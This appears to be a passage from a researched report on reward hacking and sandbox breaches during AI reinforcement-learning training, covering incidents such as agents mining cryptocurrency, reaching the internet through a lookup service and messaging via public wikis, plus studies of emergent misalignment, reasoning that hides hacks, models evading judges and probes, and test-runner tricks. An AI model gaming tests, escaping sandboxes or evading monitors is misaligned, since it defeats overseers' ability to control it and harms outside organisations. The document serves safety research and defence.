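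It does show that a bypass can spread without any training. More than 50 agents found the main message board within hours of its first message. Some agents risked their own task to run experiments that would teach the others something. In a training run, one discovery could similarly reach many rollouts before the next update, and x would jump instead of climbing slowly from 1 in 10,000.

### Harm without a payoff

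A gap in a sandbox can do damage even if using it never raises the reward. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent model. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the alerts recurred, they compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with rollouts in which the agent was running code.

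In one case the agent opened a connection to an outside machine, which could have used it to access the server. In others it used the developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had prompted the agent to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

The paper attributes the behaviour to optimisation by reinforcement learning, but gives no rates and does not compare the rewards of these rollouts with those of others. The behaviour may have been reinforced because it occurred in successful rollouts, or it may have come from something the model had learned before. The training curves did not reveal it. The first warning came from a firewall unrelated to grading, which is a good reason to monitor a sandbox's network separately from its rewards.

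An agent sometimes fails its task because it interferes with the training platform. Zarov and colleagues saw agents probe the platform in 25 environments. In one that taught hacking skills, this happened in 23 of 146 sessions. Some agents tried to stop the program that ran their commands, which ended their own session.

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September 2026, this time during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* summarises the company's account. The agent had to use a stored copy of the web to identify a person from biographical clues. When its search tool returned unrelated results, it guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public benchmark of difficult searches. It found the benchmark's questions in the stored copy and looked through them for the answer. It then tested its network access and found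 that the service for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world. It used that service to send questions to a public chatbot, and 14 of them contained clues from the task.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes but that the automatic shutdown failed. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. It said that it would not resume training the model involved "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". If so, the agent tried this bypass even though it did not raise its reward, which fits the earlier evidence that a disposition can come from something other than the reward in question. A single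 rollout cannot show whether the penalty would have reduced such attempts over time, or how reliably the grader would have caught them.

Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool widely used in web software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws its agents had found. The day before, METR and Redwood had disclosed weaknesses found in a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all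 the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Harm outside the sandbox falls on people who have no part in the training and may not know about it. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes agents on a web-research benchmark that spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages by editing public wikis. Outside researchers discovered the messages. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer can discard a model that has learned a bypass, but the organisations still have to find out what the agents did and replace any exposed credentials.

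## What else does a model learn from a hole that pays, and what limits the harm?

An agent that earns reward through a hole in its sandbox learns to use that hole. It may also learn something broader, for instance that it is the kind of agent that cheats, and then misbehave in situations where there are no tests to pass. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on one narrow fault produces misconduct in unrelated settings.

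MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic looked for it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model knowledge of three tricks for fooling a test runner, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs in which the tricks worked. One trick ends the tests early with a signal that means success, another returns an object that counts as equal to anything, and the third adds a settings file that makes failed tests appear as passes.

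The researchers taught the model about the tricks in one of two ways. They either described the tricks in the system prompt, or first trained the model on invented news articles, research papers and blog posts about them and never mentioned the tricks in later prompts. The second method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, simulates something that could easily happen by accident, because text about reward hacking can slip into a model's pretraining data.

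After learning to hack, the model misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks. It feigned good values, went along with malicious requests and tried to sabotage code. In a later replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) note that MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no rise in misalignment from the documents alone. This suggests that the rewarded hacking caused the misalignment, rather than reading about hacking.

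Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in conversation but not in agentic tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues report three remedies that worked better: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. Hardening aims to prevent the hacking, and the other two remedies matter when a hole has stayed open.

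Models may learn broader misbehavior from cheating even without reinforcement learning. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of harmless cheating, and some of the models then misbehaved in unrelated ways.

### The UK replication

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models because outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's environments or Claude's weights. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, whose developers publish every stage of its training, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The tasks were competition programming problems, and the models could use the same three tricks. The reward was 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for laying out the reasoning in the required format.

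In the prompted version, the prompt described the tricks and told the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to hack in most runs. In the version with 70,000 invented documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Golechha and colleagues then measured misalignment as the average share of misaligned answers across six evaluations. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers, counting them as misaligned only if they showed clear ill intent. The table shows the averages and the results of two of the six evaluations for some of the runs that learned to hack.

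| Model and source of knowledge | Average | Frames a colleague | Disrupts a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |

The misbehaviour was more uneven than the averages suggest. In the first run, framing a colleague accounted for 65 of the 77 percentage points that make up the average, and two of the six evaluations must have contributed almost nothing. The models had become willing to do particular bad things in particular scenarios, since general malice would have shown up in all six evaluations.

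In their replication, Golechha and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning with the tricks disabled, a control that earlier comparisons of exploit rates lacked. This separates the effect of the hole from that of training. Olmo 32B with documents was significantly more misaligned than its control. The difference is less clear for Olmo 7B because its control had itself drifted slightly towards misalignment, so training was apparently not entirely harmless even with those holes closed.

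Some results differ from Anthropic's. Training on the documents alone raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning. This weakens the inference that rewarded hacking causes all the misalignment, at least in these models. In earlier preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to hack, without demonstrating it, could increase or decrease hacking.

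Most importantly, hacking was consistent across runs, but serious misalignment varied. Open models may have less misalignment to reveal. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, an established way to produce emergent misalignment, the score rose by only about 4 points. The stricter judge would also lower the rates. The UK result therefore supports the claim that rewarded hacking can spread into other misconduct, but it gives little basis for predicting how much a particular model will show.

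### Hidden reasoning and copied hacks

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four more open models with the same three tricks on 1,461 hard programming problems. All four learned to hack, whether the knowledge came from the prompt or from documents. Prompts that forbade hacking delayed it and made it rarer but did not prevent it. When questioned, one model could still identify the tricks as reward hacks, yet it described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking.

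A judge compared the models' written reasoning with their code. In the document version, the reasoning concealed or disguised about 30 percent of the hacks by two Qwen models and nearly all of those by Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. Nothing in the training rewarded concealment. Auditors who read only the reasoning would miss many hacks that are plain in the code.

The hacks also spread to models that had never trained in the leaky environment. Hu and colleagues gave other models new problems, along with three to ten reference programs written by a model that had learned to hack. All the reference programs had passed the tests. With ten references containing the settings-file trick, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a confirmed hack in 85 percent of its programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77 percent, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1 percent, so capability alone does not explain which models copy the hacks.

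### An Opus trained on 80 hackable environments

The open models were small, and the researchers had given them the tricks. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested a large model on holes that had arisen naturally. They trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus, on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that the company knew were hackable. Hacker-Opus is their estimate of what a normal training run might have produced if the company had not tried to prevent and detect hacking.

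Hacker-Opus learned to hack and then went much further in simulations of the summer's incidents. In one modelled on the attack on Hugging Face, it attacked its package manager, stole credentials, moved through the computing cluster and tried to take over the grader. In another, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered an attack and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus confirmed that the target appeared real, then carried out the attack. It also tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building bioweapons.

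The model's misconduct depended heavily on the situation, and it seemed aligned when no grader was apparent and no misdeed would have earned a high score. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or any interest in reward beyond the current task. They describe a model that will do almost anything to score well on its current task. This is less alarming than a model with hidden long-term plans, but ordinary alignment tests barely detect it. To detect it, a tester has to include a grader in the scenario and leave a way to cheat.

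Hacker-Opus's starting checkpoint never attacked anything without authorisation. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents. Hacker-Opus had more reinforcement learning than that checkpoint, as well as exposure to the hacks, so a third model trained on the same 80 environments after repair would make the comparison stronger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that another language model simulated the results of every tool call. The attacks therefore reached no real system, and Hacker-Opus may have behaved this way partly because the setting was artificial.

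### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting leaves the hole open and changes the instructions. During training, developers tell the model in the prompt that exploiting the environment is acceptable, or ask it to do so, and they remove that sentence after training. The permission has to stay in the prompt while the model learns. Azarbal and colleagues saw more hacking when they deleted a similar instruction before training.

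*Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, an online essay with a rival proposal, gives the usual explanation: a helpful and honest assistant does not cheat on tests, so rewarding a model for cheating pushes it towards a less honest character. If the prompt permits the cheating, it no longer conflicts with honesty, and rewarding it is less likely to change anything else about the model. The essay puts the reduction in damage at roughly 75 to 90 percent.

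A simple mathematical model shows a more mechanical reason. Let the logit for hacking be g + s, where g is a general tendency to hack under every prompt and s is specific to the training prompt. Suppose training raises g and s equally fast until their sum reaches 4.6, at which point the model hacks 99 percent of the time.

- With an ordinary prompt, the model starts by hacking once in 10,000 rollouts, so g = −9.2 and s = 0. Training has to add 13.8, half of which goes to g. Under other prompts the model then hacks about 9 percent of the time.
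- With a permissive prompt that makes the model hack half the time from the start, g = −9.2 and s = 9.2. Training has to add only 4.6, and under other prompts the model then hacks about 0.1 percent of the time.

These invented numbers illustrate two properties of the method. First, the prompt must raise the hacking rate at the start, because this leaves training with less to change. Second, the model still hacks 99 percent of the time in the environment itself. It has not learned to fix the bugs, and its scores there are as uninformative as before.

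The UK replication did not confirm the benefit of inoculation prompts. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B six times, each time with a different sentence at the end of the prompt, ranging from a request to hack to a statement that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack every time, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to. It framed a colleague and disrupted a monitor most often after training with inoculation prompts, the opposite of the intended effect. Golechha and colleagues ran each prompt only once, under settings they later found tend to produce less misalignment, so the replication failed to reproduce the benefit but hardly refutes it.

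Another practical objection is that permission to exploit the environment raises the attempt rate during training, when a sandbox may still have routes to other people's systems. A model permitted to cheat its tests may go beyond them, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. It seems unwise to use the method in any sandbox whose isolation is in doubt. Even its supporters treat it as a second line of defense. One of the researchers behind Hacker-Opus recommends it alongside attacks on the environments and monitoring of transcripts, to soften the effects of any hacking those measures miss.

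### Penalise the hack or discard the rollout?

When a monitor flags a rollout, developers can penalise it or screen it (drop it from the update). *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares the two methods in three environments where a small model, Qwen3-4B, learns to hack without any hint.

- In a coding task, it can redefine the function that runs the tests.
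- In a medical chat, it earns partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess.
- In a biography task, it earns more for including many facts, and can invent them.

They ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds. This matters because the same method often works in one run and fails in the next. Even ten runs leave doubt, because a method that fails one time in five would pass all ten about 11 percent of the time.

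The monitors were either activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, or judges, which are larger language models that read its output. With a plain penalty, neither kind protected the coding task, and most runs still ended in hacking.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. A program that compiles earns 0.5, passing the tests adds 3, and a flag subtracts 3. Let a be the monitor's accuracy, with errors at random, and h the share of problems the model solves honestly. Assuming every program compiles, the expected rewards are

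- for a hack: 3.5 − 3a
- for an honest attempt: 0.5 + 3h − 3(1 − a)

Honest work pays at least as well when

a ≥ 1 − h/2.

Wong and colleagues observed a solve rate of about 35 percent when hacking broke out. At that rate, with a monitor that is 90 percent accurate, a hack earns an expected reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt earns about 1.25. The monitor's accuracy has to exceed roughly 82 percent to keep hacks from earning more than honest attempts. The required accuracy rises to 90 percent at a solve rate of 20 percent, and to 100 percent on problems the model can never solve.

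This fits another finding by Wong and colleagues. When they mixed in easier problems, raising the model's initial solve rate from 20 to 49 percent, hacking emerged in only 60 percent of unmonitored runs, compared with all of them on the hard set. In the runs where it emerged, it did so about 70 steps later.

The rest of the reason is that real monitors don't err at random. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping correct labels at random, and these suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Unlike random errors, a real monitor's errors have patterns that a model can learn.

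### How the model got past the monitors

Any penalty for detected misconduct also rewards misconduct that escapes detection, which is the general worry about training against a monitor. The coding runs included cases of this.

The share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5 percent without a judge monitoring the model to 29 percent with one, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5 to 21 percent. A few programs printed a message that all tests had passed. Each feature correlated very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so none of them explains the evasion by itself. But the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent over the first three runs, and the accuracy of three other judges that the model had not encountered fell by 30 to 34 percent on the same outputs. A second judge of the same kind would therefore have helped less than one might hope.

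When trained against the probe, the model first exploited hacks that the probe had always missed. Later, its internal activity shifted so that the probe's scores fell even on hacks it had once recognised. An ordinary penalty was enough to cause this shift, although the training never exposed the probe's workings. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the same seeds, this probe stopped hacking completely and no shift occurred. With new seeds, it still suppressed hacking, but the shift returned at full strength.

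Screening prevented the shift, because a discarded rollout gives the model no signal about what the probe flags. But it did not prevent hacking, because the hacks the probe missed stayed in the data with full reward. With judges, screening was no better than penalties.

Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also caused more evasion. Under the strongest penalty, which grew with the probe's score and counted double, the model in 40 percent of runs gave only wrong answers and earned its reward by lowering the probe's score.

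Wong and colleagues therefore recommend using the most capable judge available, setting it to flag freely even though this causes more false alarms, screening instead of penalising when the monitor is a probe, and adding easier problems. A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted its performance during training. Four judges scored about equally on a fixed test set, but the more capable ones held up better once the model began to adapt.

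With these changes, the judge reduced sycophancy in the medical task to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and cut invented facts in the biographies by 86 percentage points. The probe cut invented facts by only 9 points, and screening and easier data made the biographies slightly worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier version with two environments, concluded that its best methods matched training without a loophole. But in the later paper, no method it tried removed hacking entirely without some loss of performance. Qwen3-4B is also very small by current standards and wrote no reasoning, and a frontier model would presumably find subtler ways past a judge.

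### Paying the agent to report the hole

*Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* proposes giving an agent more reward for honestly reporting a hole than for passing the task. The agent would report the hole through a special tool and, if the report is correct, receive 110 percent of the reward for passing. The author describes the idea as untested but plausible.

The essay proposes that an agent prove it has found a hack by describing it and submitting two nearly identical answers. Both look wrong, but only the one containing the hack passes. Several language-model judges check the claim and a person confirms it. To discourage false reports, developers would include some environments they trust to be secure. Others would contain a known hole, so that developers could catch and punish an agent that used it without reporting it. If the judges occasionally reject a report, the agent gets the task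 again without the option of reporting.

Whether reporting beats quiet hacking depends on the judges. Suppose a silent hack always works and earns 1, the judges accept a true report with probability v, and after a rejection the agent solves the task honestly with probability H. Reporting pays at least as well when

1.1v + (1 − v)H ≥ 1.

The judges have to accept at least 91 percent of true reports on a task the agent cannot solve, and at least 80 percent on a task it solves 60 percent of the time. Planted holes with punishments would lower both figures by making silence riskier.

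Under GRPO, the bonus can penalize honest fixes. If seven of eight rollouts report a hole and score 1.1, while the eighth fixes the bug honestly and scores 1, the honest fix has the lowest score in the group. Its advantage is −2.65, the same as for a single failure among seven successes. Scoring reports at exactly 1 would avoid this, but the agent would then have no incentive to report the hole rather than use it silently. Scoring reports separately from solutions might work, though nobody appears to have tried it.

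The scheme also trains agents to look for holes. The essay's author acknowledges that this could make them better at hacking, which a dishonest user might exploit. An agent could also exploit the scheme itself by persuading the judges to accept false reports, which would earn the 110 percent reward.

A discussion under *RLVR that rewards red teaming the training environment* suggests not using judges for the worst cases. An agent that has read a secret file or reached a forbidden network can prove it by producing something it should not have access to, and simple software can verify that. This would cover breaches of access but not weak tests, where somebody still has to decide whether a passing answer is good.

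### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2026

Both companies have named their reinforcement-learning environments as a source of the year's incidents, as Fortune (2026) reported in September. Anthropic says that environments that invite cheating, or that cannot be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, though it does not regard them as the only cause.

Anthropic's countermeasures began before the summer. In February, staff noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training. A rollback removes the updates that formed the habit, which a repair does not. But it works only if someone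 notices the problem early, and losing three days of training is a much smaller setback than losing months.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. The review flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacks to broken tasks. Some flawed environments stayed in training too long because human reviewers had dismissed correct alarms as false.

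On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. During the pause it built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape the sandbox, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. The company does not explain the modification, which is the most interesting part given the results of Wong and colleagues. Most training had resumed by the time of the disclosure, but some environments remained closed until people could review them by hand or an updated classifier was ready.

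A month later, on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed broader rules. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to be as rigorous about AI models, because they change in unexpected ways as they grow more capable.

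The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model.

- Agents and people should review the training tasks, and graders should penalise attempts to exploit them.
- Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that training does not teach it to disguise its thoughts.
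- Developers should attack the sandboxes, and every service a model can reach, with checkpoints from the run itself.
- Transcripts should go into storage that nobody can edit afterwards.
- Monitors should alert a person on call and pause the run automatically.

Keeping the reasoning from the graders protects one source of evidence, but it does not make the penalties safe. Wong and colleagues' model wrote no reasoning and still learned to get hacks past a judge that saw only its output.

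Monitors that alert people without changing the reward put less of this pressure on the model. OpenAI has moved in that direction. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that now covers all of the company's frontier reinforcement-learning runs. Probes look for suspicious internal activity, reviewer models examine reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the whole transcript before the system alerts an engineer. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. A replay is an easier test than live use, though, because the designers knew what had happened and the agents had never trained with the system in place.

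OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It says it keeps frontier training offline because, during research, it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm and so relies heavily on restricting what the model can reach.
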